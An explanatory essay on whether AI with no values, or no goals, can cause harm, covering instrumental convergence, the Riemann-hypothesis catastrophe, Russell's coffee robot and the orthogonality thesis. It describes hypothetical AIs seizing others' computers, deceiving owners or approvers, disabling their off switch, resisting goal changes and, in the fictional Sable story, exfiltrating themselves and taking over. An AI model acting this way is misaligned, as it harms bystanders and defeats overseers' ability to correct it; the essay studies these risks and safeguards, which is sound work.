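# Can an AI without values cause harm, and can thinking be separated from goals?

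## What the question asks

AI alignment is the field that studies how to make artificial intelligence do what people intend. One of its older disputes is about machines that only think. A laboratory might give a machine the single task of proving a conjecture that mathematicians have failed to prove for a century. The machine would have no feelings about the people in the building and no fear of being switched off. Could it still do harm if its only goal were the proof? And could its builders go further and give it no goal at all, so that it understood the mathematics and answered their questions but pursued nothing?

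Many people find it odd to worry that an AI without values could cause harm, because thinking seems harmless. An opinion essay in the Greek newspaper To Vima draws on Aristotle to argue that intellect alone does not desire. An AI that solved problems but left humans to pursue the goals would therefore find the same solutions as one that pursued goals itself, and would create no alignment problem. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) argued the opposite in *AGI-08 Talk*, saying that even a chess robot will resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and try to steal resources unless its designers are very careful. Neither side expects malice, but they disagree about how having a goal affects a capable machine, partly because some of the words involved have several meanings.

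### Optimisers, objectives and world models

An *optimiser* is a system that searches among options for the one that scores best on some measure, as a route planner searches among roads for the quickest drive. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define an optimiser as a system that itself searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on a measure it explicitly represents. A bottle cap holds water in, but it is not an optimiser because the person who designed it did all the searching. Behaviour alone does not show that something is an optimiser, because an observer can describe any object as maximising something. Such a description adds nothing, as when someone says that a brick maximises the extent to which it behaves like a brick.

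The measure is called the *objective*, a word with two uses in machine learning. Engineers have a training objective, and an algorithm adjusts the system until the system scores well on that objective. The finished system may or may not have an objective of its own. Most image classifiers score well in training without searching for anything. Where a trained system does search, its own objective can differ from the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a system that learns to run mazes in which every door happens to be red. The training objective gives 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. A system that heads for red things scores the same as one that heads for doors, and nobody can tell which it is until someone puts it in a maze with blue doors. This is a toy example, not an experiment, but it shows that the training objective does not determine what, if anything, the system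 pursues.

A *world model* is the part of a system that represents how things are and what would follow from an action. It contains no verdict on which result would be better. To choose, a system also needs a ranking, which economists write as a utility function: a number for each outcome that expresses how desirable it is. A system with both can score an action *a* by adding up over the possible outcomes *o*:

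score(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

P(o | a), the probability of the outcome given the action, comes from the world model. U(o) comes from the *value-setting*, which is whatever determines which outcomes the system counts as better or worse. Suppose a chess program counts a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Its world model gives move A a 60% chance of a win, 20% of a draw and 20% of a loss, and gives move B a 50% chance of a win and 50% of a draw. A scores 0.7 and B scores 0.75, so the program plays B. If its programmers change the value of a draw to 0, A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.5, so the program plays A even though its forecasts are the same.

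A system pursues a *final goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* only as a means to something else. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI whose sole final goal is to calculate digits of pi. The AI doesn't have to value its own survival for its own sake, but it will calculate more digits if it keeps running, so survival becomes an instrumental goal. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that the same means, such as resources and continued operation, are useful for very different final goals.

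### Prediction, reward and agency

Today's AI systems get their abilities mainly from two kinds of training. Both adjust a neural network, a large web of simple processing units whose connections have numerical strengths. The first is training by prediction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers expose a model to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio. With text, the model predicts what comes next, and the algorithm adjusts the connections when the prediction is poor. Training by reinforcement usually follows, in which developers give positive feedback for desirable outputs and negative feedback for undesirable ones. This feedback is called *reward*. It is a score that the training algorithm uses, and the method doesn't require the system to enjoy it. *Value-reinforcement* is training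 that strengthens behaviour because its results scored well.

The two sorts of training differ in what the score depends on. A prediction about existing text scores well if it matches the text, whatever anyone later does with it. An output under reinforcement can score well because of its effects, such as a satisfied user. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that a classifier that learns only from how probable it made the correct answers has no goal, since its objective follows naturally from making observations, but that it has a preference if its designers artificially give one class double weight. For example, if the designers of a program that reads X-rays count a missed tumour twice, its reports will lean towards "tumour" for reasons that are not in the X-rays.

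A *predictor* is a system that reports how likely things are, and an *agent* is one that chooses outputs for the results they bring about. An agent can make predictions too. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and also wants to forecast the result correctly. He can forecast a defeat and then throw the match to make the forecast come true. His aim, like the laboratory machine's proof, is a *cognitive objective*, meaning one about knowing or solving something. If engineers only use accuracy to measure a system during training, they may end up with nothing more than a predictor. But if the system itself pursues accuracy by whatever means it has, it is an agent. A training process has *consequence invariance* if it never selects a predictor for the real-world effects of its answers. Advocates of consequence invariance hope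 it will prevent a predictor from turning into an agent.

Language models are hard to classify as having or lacking goals. Fornasiere and colleagues hold that a language model has no goal when considered only as a model of human text. Developers can easily add one through further training on instructions, reinforcement, or scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it plan and use tools. Even without further training, a model that continues a text in which someone has a goal will often produce what an agent would write, because the people who wrote its training data were agents.

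### What "values" can mean

When people say that a machine has values, some mean moral concern, which is giving weight to the welfare of others or to right and wrong. Some mean felt drives, such as curiosity or a fear of death. Others mean only that a ranking of outcomes guides its actions. *Embedded values* are moral concerns or felt drives that designers build into a system, as distinct from its objective.

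An ordinary chess program has the ranking but neither of the other two. Its programmers rank a win above a draw and a draw above a loss, and it chooses moves accordingly. It has no concern for its opponent, and hardly anyone thinks that losing hurts it. Fornasiere and colleagues still class a chess engine as goal-directed, because it "prefers winning to losing". LawZero uses "care" in a similarly weak sense, in which a system cares about the consequences of its outputs if they in some way influence those outputs. In this sense, the chess program cares about checkmate, and the laboratory machine can care about its proof without feeling anything.

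Much of the intuition that a pure thinker is safe depends on switching between these meanings. A machine may have no fear of death, but it does not follow that it has no reason to avoid its off switch. An article in Scientific American gives the example of a robot whose only directive is to fetch coffee. The robot has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if nobody built that reason in, because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. Bostrom objects for a related reason to Omohundro's phrase "AI drives", which suggests a felt tug that willpower might resist. He notes that people file tax returns to avoid trouble, but no one would say they have a drive to do it.

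Knowing about morality is also different from having moral values. LawZero expects its proposed predictor to be able to forecast whether an action would violate a given moral principle, but says the predictor would not care about the principle.

The chess program shows only that a ranking can exist without concern or feeling. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues against Omohundro that a chess program's goal has meaning only inside the search space its makers defined, and that more computing power would not make it look for ways to win outside that space. This seems right for ordinary chess engines, because their options are legal moves and disabling an off switch is not one. Omohundro's chess robot, however, acts in the world and counts the games it will play there, so how far a machine's options extend matters as much as what it ranks highest.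 The 2018 essay also raises the case of algorithms with a wider search space, and the real disagreement is about those.

### Three claims that people run together

In terms of the formula above, people argue about three separate questions: whether a good P comes with a particular U, what a system with a morally empty U would do, and whether anyone can build an excellent P with no U.

- The *independence claim*: ability does not fix goals. Its best-known form is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.
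- The *harm claim*: a goal with no moral content can lead a capable system to do harm.
- The *separation claim*: builders can have high ability with no goal at all.

A person can accept independence and harm and still reject separation. Learning about the world involves choosing which hypotheses to try, what to attend to, and how to use computing time. If no system could make those choices well without ranking outcomes in the world, every capable machine would have some goal, and separation would be false. Independence and harm could still hold, because that goal could be almost anything and many of the possible goals would be dangerous.

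The orthogonality thesis gives only limited support to the idea that thinking can be separated from goals. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point is a possible agent, so every agent on the graph has a goal. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, comes closer to an argument for separation. If aliens offered a fortune for every paperclip, he writes, people would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many, because "how many paperclips would result from this policy?" is a plain question of fact. The reasoning is the same whether or not the reasoner wants paperclips. This is a good reason to think that P and U are different things, but it doesn't show that P can exist without U, because the people in the example still want the fortune.

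Other combinations of views are possible. A philosopher might deny that intelligence and goals are independent, on the grounds that any sufficiently intelligent agent would recognise moral truths and act on them, but grant that a predictor which never acts is possible. Someone persuaded by the point about search spaces might accept that a machine can have any goal but deny that a goal about chess or algebra would ever lead it to interfere with people. The essay in To Vima moves quickly from Hume's remark that reason is the slave of the passions to a recommendation that engineers keep AI free of desires. Hume's remark concerns whether reasoning supplies motives. He did not address whether a machine can become a good reasoner without motives, which is an engineering question.

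### The proposal to separate understanding from preference

Some researchers who are trying to separate thinking from goals accept that an AI without values can cause harm. LawZero, a nonprofit laboratory founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing Scientist AI, a design for a highly capable system with no goals of its own. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) cite theoretical arguments that self-preservation and power-seeking follow almost universally from goal-directed optimisation. They want a predictor that is "disinterested", meaning that it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about.

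According to LawZero's *Research* page, the principle behind its work is that understanding, however deep or broad, "can be disentangled from preference over how the world unfolds". Fornasiere and colleagues support this with the laws of physics. Gravity pulls an apple down whatever the moral character of the person asleep under the tree, and a simulator that ran on such laws would predict without preferring anything. This establishes that prediction without preference is possible in principle. But human scientists, who had plenty of goals, found the laws and would write the simulator, so the example leaves open the harder question of whether a system can learn such things from data without picking up preferences, as LawZero needs. In a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio himself asked whether goals can be completely separated from understanding, and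 remarked that in humans they are not.

The proposal also limits what "no goal" means. Training still has a cognitive objective, which is accuracy on a fixed body of data. The finished predictor is supposed to have no preference among states of the world, not even for those in which it knows more. Fornasiere and colleagues write that if two theories fit all past observations equally well, Scientist AI averages across them and does not seek an experiment to decide between them. Most people would imagine the laboratory machine, by contrast, as trying to find the proof.

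Fornasiere and colleagues treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree, so the evidence may support separating thinking from goals up to some level of ability and not beyond. That evidence comes in several kinds. Philosophical argument can show whether the claims are coherent and which of them follow from others, but not what a given training run will produce. Theorems hold for every system that meets their assumptions, so the dispute moves to whether real systems meet them. Brains are the one kind of intelligence that nobody engineered, and the neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins thinks that the neocortex, the brain's outer sheet, learns a model of the world while its motives come from elsewhere. Machine-learning systems that learn first and receive goals later are the most direct evidence on separation, at the scales people have tried. Tests on language models show what trained systems do when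 a task conflicts with what people want, mostly in situations that researchers have staged.

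## How a purely intellectual goal could lead to harm

The best-known example of a thinking machine causing harm is a thought experiment in which someone asks a very capable AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. More computing power would help, so the AI converts all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware, including people's bodies, and everyone dies.

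Writers usually credit the idea to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, but the evidence is thin. LessWrong's reference entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* states only that the idea "possibly originates" with him in a slightly different form. Minsky (1984) did publish the general worry in an afterword to Vernor Vinge's novella *True Names*. He expected people to stop writing programs step by step and instead tell computers what they wanted done. He thought this was dangerous because giving a servant more freedom to choose the means exposes people to more accidents. His examples were Faust, the Sorcerer's Apprentice and the Monkey's Paw.

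Bostrom developed the Riemann case in *Superintelligence* (2014), where the AI also uses the atoms of the people who had wanted to know the answer. He classes it as "infrastructure profusion", a failure in which a system keeps building machinery to serve a goal that looked modest. He argues that a goal with a clear endpoint doesn't prevent this, because a system that reasons with probabilities is never completely certain that it has finished. An AI told to make exactly a million paperclips could keep building equipment to recount them. The same applies to a machine whose only goal is to have a correct proof, since every extra check makes success slightly more probable.

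### The argument in five premises

It is easier to see where the story might go wrong if its assumptions are written out:

1. The system has an objective that scores states of the world. It counts whether a correct proof exists at the end, however the proof came about.
2. Thinking uses physical resources, such as chips and electricity, and more of them would raise the chance of success.
3. The system can act to get more resources.
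4. It searches widely enough to find plans that take those resources from other people.
5. Nothing in its score counts what happens to bystanders.

If all five premises are true, the system will choose a plan that harms people whenever that plan is more likely to produce the proof than any harmless plan. None of the premises involves feelings, malice or a fear of death.

Suppose the machine has two plans for finding a proof. Plan A uses the machines it already has and succeeds with probability 0.90. Plan B seizes other people's machines and succeeds with probability 0.99. If a proof counts as 1 and no proof as 0, each plan's expected score is its probability of success, so an optimiser that scores only success picks B. It would still pick B if A succeeded with probability 0.989, because B would still score slightly higher.

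The designers could subtract a penalty from the score of any plan that involves seizure. B then scores 0.99 minus the penalty, so any penalty above 0.09 makes the machine pick A. They could also remove B from the options, and the machine would pick A without any penalty.

The penalty has to be large enough compared with the value of the goal. If a proof counts as 1,000 instead of 1, the penalty has to exceed 90. It also has to cover the right actions. Suppose the designers set a penalty of 0.2 for seizing machines but don't think to penalize tricking the owners into lending them, and plan C does this with a 0.98 chance of success. B now scores 0.79 and A still scores 0.90, so the system picks C, which scores 0.98.

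B's 0.99 chance of success also depends on nobody stopping the seizure. If the owners would probably notice and shut the machine down, B's chance might be only 0.70, and the machine would pick A even without a penalty. An observer would see the same good behaviour as from a machine with a proper penalty. The two would behave differently only if the machine without a penalty became good enough at seizing computers to raise B's chance above 0.90.

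Common safeguards each work by making one of the premises false:

| Safeguard | Premise it removes | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Build a predictor with no preference among states of the world | 1 | Training produces a preference anyway |
| Give credit only for work done on a fixed amount of hardware | 2 | The system uses extra hardware without anyone noticing |
| Cut off access to networks, money and other machines | 3 | People who follow the system's advice get the resources for it |
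| Allow only steps in a formal proof as options | 4 | Users want a more general assistant and widen the options |
| Penalise harm to others, or require human approval | 5 | The penalty misses a kind of harm, or the system misleads the person approving |

This argument needs all five premises, so one reliable safeguard is enough to block it. Most people who find the argument alarming doubt that any safeguard would stay reliable as systems became more capable and their owners gave them more to do.

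### The proof of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it. They then announced that they had full confidence in the proof and congratulated Alpöge. Bostrom's machine would have kept checking, because it would see no value in using the computers for anything else.

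An AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis without computing on an astronomical scale. This counts against one detail of the story, the suggestion that the problem might require such computing, but the numbered argument doesn't depend on that detail. Premise 2 requires only that extra resources would improve the chance of success, and in the example, plan A would probably have worked too.

The proof is a weak test of the argument, mainly because the circumstances were so different from those in the thought experiment. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) credits the solution to Claude, but Alpöge describes joint work. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his statement, in which he recalls that the two of them were combining ideas from a simplified setting and that he guided them to the right analogous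 situation, before Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus stresses that the work took months of expert guidance and that Alpöge did not just type in "Solve Riemann" and wait. Developers also train models like Claude to behave acceptably towards people, so Anthropic had not built it only to score proofs, and premise 5 was at least partly false.

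An episode from that summer is closer to the thought experiment. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that a staff member asked Claude to take "a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude failed to prove it but improved a known lower bound on the fraction of the Riemann zeta function's zeros that behave as the hypothesis requires. Most of the 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October also came from one prompt each, according to a Quanta Magazine report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). The report contrasts these results with Alpöge's months of work. A machine can therefore work on a hard mathematical problem, with little guidance, without trying to take over anything.

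Snider (2026) points out in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* that people can now leave Claude working unsupervised on a computer for weeks, and that it reached a superhuman level in mathematics without broad desires about the real world. Claude could have hacked into Harvard's mathematics department to look for someone else's solution, but it didn't, and Alpöge quietly released a PDF on a Friday.

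This is good evidence against the view that great mathematical ability brings a drive to acquire resources. It is weaker evidence about what the system would do if it had a promising plan B. Snider says that if Claude had tried to hack Harvard, he would have expected security procedures to intervene. Those procedures were introduced after an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The lack of an incident this time fits a system that would not choose such a plan, but it also fits one that had no good chance of carrying it out. One commenter on Snider's post expects today's kind of alignment to fail the first time a superintelligence has a strong motive to defeat it, though he admits that this is an intuition rather than an argument.

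Yudkowsky drew a darker conclusion in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes. He says people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance more often than any other result as a warning sign of dangerous AI. He expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can test, including improving AI. If he is right, premises 3 and 4 will become easier to satisfy, because more capable systems can do more and find more plans. His remarks about methods don't bear on premise 5, which concerns what the systems count against a plan.

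### Basic drives and the coffee robot

Omohundro extended the argument beyond computing power in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which argued that systems with very different goals would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves, acquire resources and keep their goals from being changed. The last of these is the least obvious. Suppose engineers plan to switch the Riemann machine to weather forecasting. The machine scores futures by whether they contain the proof, and a future in which it forecasts the weather probably doesn't, so it gives the engineers' plan a low score. By "drive" Omohundro meant only a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so his claim allows that all the safeguards in the table could work, as long as somebody puts them in place. Later researchers have proved theorems about whether such tendencies follow for most goals.

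The computer scientist Stuart Russell simplified the case to a robot that fetches coffee, and in 2019 he publicly debated the example with Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador had argued in a Scientific American essay that people had no reason to fear a machine takeover. They said that evolution gave humans a drive to survive and dominate because it helped their ancestors, and that engineers have no need to build that drive into a machine.

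Russell answered on Facebook with a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice, which lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probabilities of what follows, and the rewards. In Russell's version, the robot gets a reward only for delivering the coffee. A human might switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Suppose the chance that the human intervenes is 1%. The robot then delivers the coffee with probability 0.99 if it leaves the human alone and with probability 1 if it presses the button, so the best policy is to press it. The same is true if the chance is one in a million. Russell pointed out that he had put no hatred or love of power into the model. When his opponents said that a different setup would give a different answer, he compared this to denying that 2 + 2 = 4 because one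 of the 2s might have been a 3.

LeCun didn't dispute the calculation. He thought nobody clever enough to build a superintelligent machine would be stupid enough to give it such an objective without safeguard terms. He also thought engineers could add more terms whenever they saw unexpected bad behaviour, much as societies use laws and education. He noted that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee. If all else failed, he suggested, people could build a second machine specialised in disabling the first.

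Russell's claim was about what follows from a given objective and LeCun's was about which objectives engineers will choose, so both could be right. LeCun expected engineers to make premise 5 false. A penalty for pressing the button would do that if it were larger than the gain in the probability of coffee. But the engineers have to think of the button first, and plan C shows how a sensible penalty can fail to cover the next plan. Adding terms later works well with machines that are too weak to resist. A stronger machine's current objective gives it a reason to prevent the correction, which is Omohundro's point about preserving goals. LeCun's point about delivered coffee is fair for a robot with one errand, but not for one that has to bring coffee every morning, and Bostrom would add that even the first robot might act to make sure the coffee had arrived. LeCun later proposed an architecture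 with safeguards inside the objective.

### Wanting as reliable steering

Russell gave his robot an objective, but engineers don't write objectives into today's AI systems that way. Someone who accepts his calculation can still ask why a trained system would have any objective about the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, offer an answer in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

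Yudkowsky and Soares use "wanting" for a pattern of behaviour. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of their book for Lawfare, explains this through their example of the chess engine Stockfish. Stockfish defends its pieces, lays traps, exploits its opponent's mistakes and wins. Yudkowsky and Soares call this wanting to win because Stockfish reliably steers the game to the same result against different opponents. They think that "if [a mind] is being trained to succeed, it is being trained to want," because training strengthens habits that contribute to winning, such as protecting the queen.

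This argument for premise 1 is plausible up to a point. A system that learns to prove hard theorems has to keep going after failed attempts and find ways around obstacles. But the obstacles it meets in training may all be mathematical. Stockfish gets around every defence on the board but never tries to distract its opponent, because it can only make chess moves. Training for success makes a system persistent in some way, but how far that persistence extends probably depends on the range of tasks in training. A system trained to run code, manage files and use the internet also learns to get around obstacles in those tasks, so the argument applies better to it than to a pure theorem-prover.

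The book tells a long story about Sable, a fictional AI that can solve the Riemann hypothesis by the time its training ends. Sable then steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and takes over the world. Kraus doubts several steps in the story. He argues that engineers can pause training and test a system, which nobody could do with evolution, the authors' favourite comparison, and he finds it unrealistic that Sable's makers do no real safety testing. AI companies and biological laboratories can also tighten their security, and cheaper models can monitor a powerful one for signs of malice. "Intelligence is not the same as power," as he puts it. Most of these objections concern premise 3. They give reasons to think plan B is less likely to succeed, but they don't show that the machine would have no use for it.

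### Whether good prediction requires steering

Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as both predicting the world and steering it. Anyone who hopes to build a pure predictor will object to combining the two. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in Reason, objects strongly that the definition assumes what their book needs to prove. If intelligence includes steering, then every highly intelligent system steers the world by definition. But an economist can understand a market without directing it, and Google Maps can predict a traffic jam without being able to clear it.

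According to *Reason*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the book's online material that good prediction sometimes involves steering as an intermediate step. To predict accurately how the physical world will behave, a system might have to run experiments, which means choosing them, getting the equipment and making sure that nothing spoils the results. A predictor that does all this for itself is acting on the world to get a better answer, and premises 1 and 3 are both true of it.

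The reviewer answers that this only shows that a system that can't steer can't make certain predictions. A weather model that can't run experiments will be less accurate than one that can, but it will still be a weather model. This is logically correct, because a lack of data makes a predictor worse without giving it any tendency to seek more. LawZero accepts the same loss of accuracy for its proposed predictor.

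The reply is less reassuring about what people will build, because if experiments improve predictions, a company that wants better predictions has a reason to let its system run them. Kraus notes that businesses are already trying to build more autonomous agents because they could be profitable. The reply also covers only experiments in the outside world. A system working on a long proof has to steer its own thinking by deciding which lemma to try next and when to abandon an approach. This doesn't by itself give it preferences about anything outside the proof. We can't tell from either side's definitions whether this steering tends to extend to the outside world as systems improve, because that depends on how training works.

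Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models themselves to carry out long tasks, and the planning happens largely inside the trained network. Snider, an optimist, writes that the laboratories are training their models for broad autonomy in the real world. The reviewer is therefore out of date in making the stronger claim that existing language models do not optimise towards goals and that the parts of AI agents that set goals and make plans rely on traditional, interpretable techniques.

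The review makes a better point about complex systems. Markets and societies react to what anyone does, often in ways nobody can predict, and a superintelligent machine would face the same uncertainty as human planners. If the machine can't predict how people will respond to a seizure, the 0.99 in the example may be too high, and plan B may be worth less than plan A. This objection is stronger against a plan to take over the world than against a plan to steal some computing time, which society might not notice.

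Soares also tells a parable about a predictor in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* on the book's website. Engineers turn up the computing power on a system that predicts the next word. It becomes superintelligent, burns every living thing for fuel and fills the galaxies with puppet shows that satisfy drives it picked up in training. It never had any feelings, and it doesn't watch the shows. The parable illustrates well that harm doesn't require feelings, but it turns the predictor into an agent in a single sentence. The reviewer in Reason disputes that step.

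### "Computers don't want"

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow argues in *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that computers have no wants. He describes a computer as a Turing machine, a device that follows simple instructions, reads and writes memory, and produces output. He grants that its behaviour can be too complex for anyone to understand, and cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can determine from a program's code what its output will be like. But he thinks it is a mistake to infer desires from our failure to understand a program. If an AI seems to pursue a goal, he writes, that is "a property of its training and not evidence of independent agency". He worries more about people who misuse AI or trust it too much.

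If Fortnow means that computers have no felt desires, that doesn't affect any of the five premises. Stockfish only follows instructions, and it will still take a careless opponent's queen. The proof machine could pick plan B in the same way, by computing two scores and acting on the higher one. Seizing the computers would harm their owners even if the behaviour was a property of the machine's training. A commenter on the post adds that if brains also work by computation, following low-level instructions can't rule out desires, since people have them.

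His complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares use metaphors instead of describing a mechanism is harder to answer, and it bears on premise 1. Stockfish has an explicit measure of how good a position is, but nobody has written one into a language model. The model's behaviour might come from many habits that look like a goal in familiar situations but fail in new ones. Another commenter suggests using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", treating something as having beliefs and desires when that is the best way to predict what it will do. This makes the disagreement partly testable. If a system wants something in the sense Yudkowsky and Soares intend, it should find ways around new obstacles, and researchers have begun to check this by telling language models mid-task that they are about to be shut down.

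## The orthogonality thesis and its critics

The orthogonality thesis holds that skill at reaching goals puts very little limit on which goals a system has. The machine in the five-premise argument, for example, is clever enough to seize other people's computers but sees nothing wrong with doing so. Many people find this combination hard to believe because they think a mind that could outwit its makers would notice that a proof is not worth a life. According to the thesis, it might notice this and still not care.

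Bostrom attached several qualifications to the thesis when he introduced it in 2012. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. He allows that a very simple system might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and that an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He claims only that the combinations of intelligence and goals are possible in principle. He adds in a footnote that it might still be hard in practice to give a chosen goal to a superintelligence, a mind far beyond human ability in almost every field.

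Bostrom's Oxford colleague Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), concedes that the thesis "taken literally, is false". He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient, and goals too complicated to use, such as one that takes the agent twenty years to look up each time. His restricted thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal. For agents that people could build, he makes the weaker claim that we can infer very little about what an agent wants from knowing that it is highly intelligent.

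### Possible, no harder, or likely

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for at least three claims. The *possibility version* is that for nearly any goal, there could be a highly intelligent agent that pursues it. The *difficulty version* is that such an agent is no harder to make than any other equally intelligent one, apart from any difficulty in the goal itself. The *likelihood version* is that intelligence and goals will have almost no connection in the AIs people actually build, so bad goals are likely unless someone prevents them.

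Yudkowsky calls the possibility version the weak form and the difficulty version the strong form. His examples clarify the strong form. Nobody could make the number of apples on a table both even and odd for any amount of money, so an agent's failure at that goal doesn't count against the thesis. But people could make a great many paperclips if someone paid them enough. The test is to compare a mind that makes paperclips for pay with one that wants them for their own sake. If the second mind had to be less intelligent, perhaps because it could keep its goal only by never noticing how pointless paperclips are, the strong form would be false, even if such a mind could exist.

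Neither form of the thesis implies that every design can have every goal, only that each goal has at least one suitable design. AIXI, for example, is a theoretical agent that learns to maximise a reward signal and is too demanding for any real computer to run. Yudkowsky points out that even its computable variant can have goals only about its sensory input, and that it would not be easy to give it a goal about diamonds in the outside world.

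The likelihood version matters most for forecasts of catastrophe but has the least support. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that writers defend the modest claim that hostile superintelligence is possible, then reason as though they had shown that intelligence and motivation are almost unrelated. That would be a bad inference. Yudkowsky himself writes that the thesis doesn't address which AI a researcher would want to build, and Armstrong thinks it is useful to designers mainly as a warning that intelligence alone won't guarantee good goals.

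*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) defines "strong" and "weak" differently. Its strong thesis is that intelligence and goals can go together in any environment, and its weak thesis is that they can in at least one. Häggström (2021) shows why the environment matters with a story in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. A more powerful AI captures a paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip in reach. If it obeys, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. Obeying produces more paperclips, so the maximiser gives up its goal. High intelligence and the goal of maximising paperclips don't stay together for long in that environment, although they could elsewhere.

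### The case for the thesis

David Hume thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. If he was right, a paperclip maximiser could learn every fact there is, including facts about what is good, without coming to want anything new. Philosophers still dispute Hume's view, but Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on it. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, an agent might have a desire strong enough to outweigh them, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs.

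Yudkowsky starts from a different remark of Hume's, that statements about what is the case differ in kind from statements about what ought to be. Looking out of the window shows whether the sun is shining but not whether one should go outside. He argues that a paperclip maximiser needs to answer only questions about what is the case. It calculates how many paperclips each plan would produce and picks the plan with the highest number. It never considers the value of human life, so it doesn't disagree with people about it. The thesis is therefore compatible with objective moral truth, because a machine that ignores morality is not evidence against it.

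Yudkowsky's example of aliens who pay for paperclips supports both the possibility version and the difficulty version, since the reasoning seems no harder for a mind that likes paperclips than for one that is paid to make them. A natural objection is that a mind with such a narrow interest would lack curiosity and so be bad at science. Yudkowsky answers that it could study electromagnetism in order to make more paperclips. If critics can see that more curiosity would produce more paperclips, a sufficiently intelligent maximiser can see it too.

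This is a good argument about planning but a weaker one about learning. The people in the example acquired their abilities while wanting food, company and many other things. The example shows that a mind that is already capable can devote itself to making paperclips, but not that a mind that wanted only paperclips from the start could have become capable. Several critics raise this objection.

Armstrong argues that the thesis is hard to deny. Anyone who rejects it has to name a kind of goal that no efficient agent could have. They would also have to believe that such an agent couldn't be produced by training, by evolution, or by a rich society with a million years to work on the problem. People already have a huge range of final goals, from those of saints to those of serial killers, and their instrumental goals vary even more. Someone with a gun to their head will do almost anything, without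 becoming less intelligent. A designer could build a similar threat into a single AI, with a simple part that measures progress towards some odd goal and punishes an intelligent part whose main goal is to survive. Armstrong also borrows an online commenter's question about how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

He thinks it very unlikely that all superintelligences would end up with one of a few goals, but finds it more plausible that some kinds of goal would be unreachable. Yudkowsky reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano gives some weight to the idea that only certain goals stay stable in powerful systems, and that the goals people would want an AI to have may be among the unstable ones.

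### Would a superintelligence discover morality?

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. A superintelligence would be better than people at finding truths, so it should find these, and one might expect it to act on them. This argument assumes that moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that knowing them makes it act accordingly. Häggström calls these assumptions the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts all this, but admits that if it were true, most of his own defence of the orthogonality thesis would fail.

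The views this argument relies on are fairly popular among specialists. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, published in the philosophy journal Analysis, cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards moral internalism, the view that a sincere moral judgement necessarily brings some motivation or reason to act on it. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. The real share is probably lower because, as Dung notes, realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

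Dung grants the critics a strong internalism and argues that it still doesn't help them. Internalists accept that some people can write excellent papers on ethics and feel no pull towards behaving well, but they deny that these people are making genuine moral judgements. They say that such people use words like "ought" without fully meaning them. If a superintelligence remarked that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, an internalist would likewise conclude that its remark was not a sincere moral judgement, which Dung says "is not comforting."

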